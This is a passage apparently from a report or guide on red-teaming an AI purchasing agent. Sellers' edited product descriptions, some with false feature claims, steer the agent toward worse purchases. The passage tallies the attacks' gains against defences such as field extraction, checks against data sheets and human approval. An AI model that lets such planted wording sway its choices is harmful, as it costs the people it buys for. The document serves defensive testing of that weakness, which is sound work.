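To test wording, a tester takes 25 edits that add no facts, tries them on 100 orders and keeps the best one. On 400 new orders, 48 purchases switch to the edited offer and 12 switch away from it, so its share of purchases rises by 9 percentage points. Staff who do not know which offer was edited judge the 48 purchases to be $15 worse on average than the original choices, and the other 12 to be no worse. The attack therefore costs the company an average of $1.80 an order (48 × $15 / 400). A seller could earn an extra $1,800 a month from it.

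As a defence, the company's software shuffles the offers and removes the platform's labels. A second model copies the facts from each description into fixed fields, and the purchasing model receives only these fields. The old edit now gives almost no advantage.

The tester then learns how the defence works and gets 25 new attempts. The best edit claims features that the product lacks, and the second model copies them into the fields. The company responds by comparing the chosen offer with the manufacturer's data sheet before it pays. If the data sheet doesn't support an important claim, a person decides. The tester learns about this check too and tries 25 more edits.

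Each row of the table uses 400 orders that played no part in the search for the edit.

| Defence | Attack | Switched to the edited offer | Switched away | Gain in points (95% interval) | Company's loss per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First edit | 48 | 12 | 9.0 (5.3 to 12.7) | $1.80 |
| Shuffling and fixed fields | First edit again | 5 | 3 | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) | $0.19 |
| Shuffling and fixed fields | New attempts | 22 | 6 | 4.0 (1.4 to 6.6) | $1.65 |
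| The same, with claims checked | New attempts | 7 | 5 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | $0.26 |

If the auditor had repeated only the first edit, the fixed fields would have appeared to remove 94% of the gain. The new attempts still gained 4 points, which would earn the seller $800 a month. The company's loss hardly fell, because products with false claims were $30 worse on average. An adversary's gain and the principal's loss can change by different amounts, so the audit has to measure both.

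With the claims check, the agent meets both limits. The check sends 3% of orders to a person at $4 each, which averages $0.12 across all orders. The fixed fields cost another $0.10 an order when offers are honest, because they omit some useful details. Together the defences cost $0.22 an order and save $1.54 on each order that contains an attack, so they pay for themselves if at least one order in seven contains one. With eight offers in each order, that happens when only about one seller in 50 attempts an attack.

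The company decides to deploy the agent but have a person approve every order above roughly $1,500. An attack still leads to a worse purchase in 7 of 400 cases, or 1.75%. If such a purchase always wastes 15% of the price, the expected loss is about 0.26% of the order's value. A $4 review is therefore worthwhile above the $1,500 threshold, if the reviewer catches the problem and attacks are common. If the agent had failed the last test, the company could have limited it to trusted sellers or kept a person in charge of every purchase.

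This approval covers only the system that the auditor tested. The company should test again when the supplier updates either model, when anyone changes the instructions, fields or reasoning setting, and when the marketplace changes its listings. The tester should first rerun the saved edits, which takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. Even if the system passes, the tester needs another 25 attempts, because a new model may have new preferences. Until the new version passes both tests, the company should keep the old one or have a person approve the orders.

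A preference can also change without an announced update, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's response to the top row did within two months. Running the saved edits on 400 orders each month would almost certainly reveal a returning 9-point gain but could easily miss a 2-point rise, so the company should also watch its real purchases for sellers whose share jumps after they change a description but not the product or its price.
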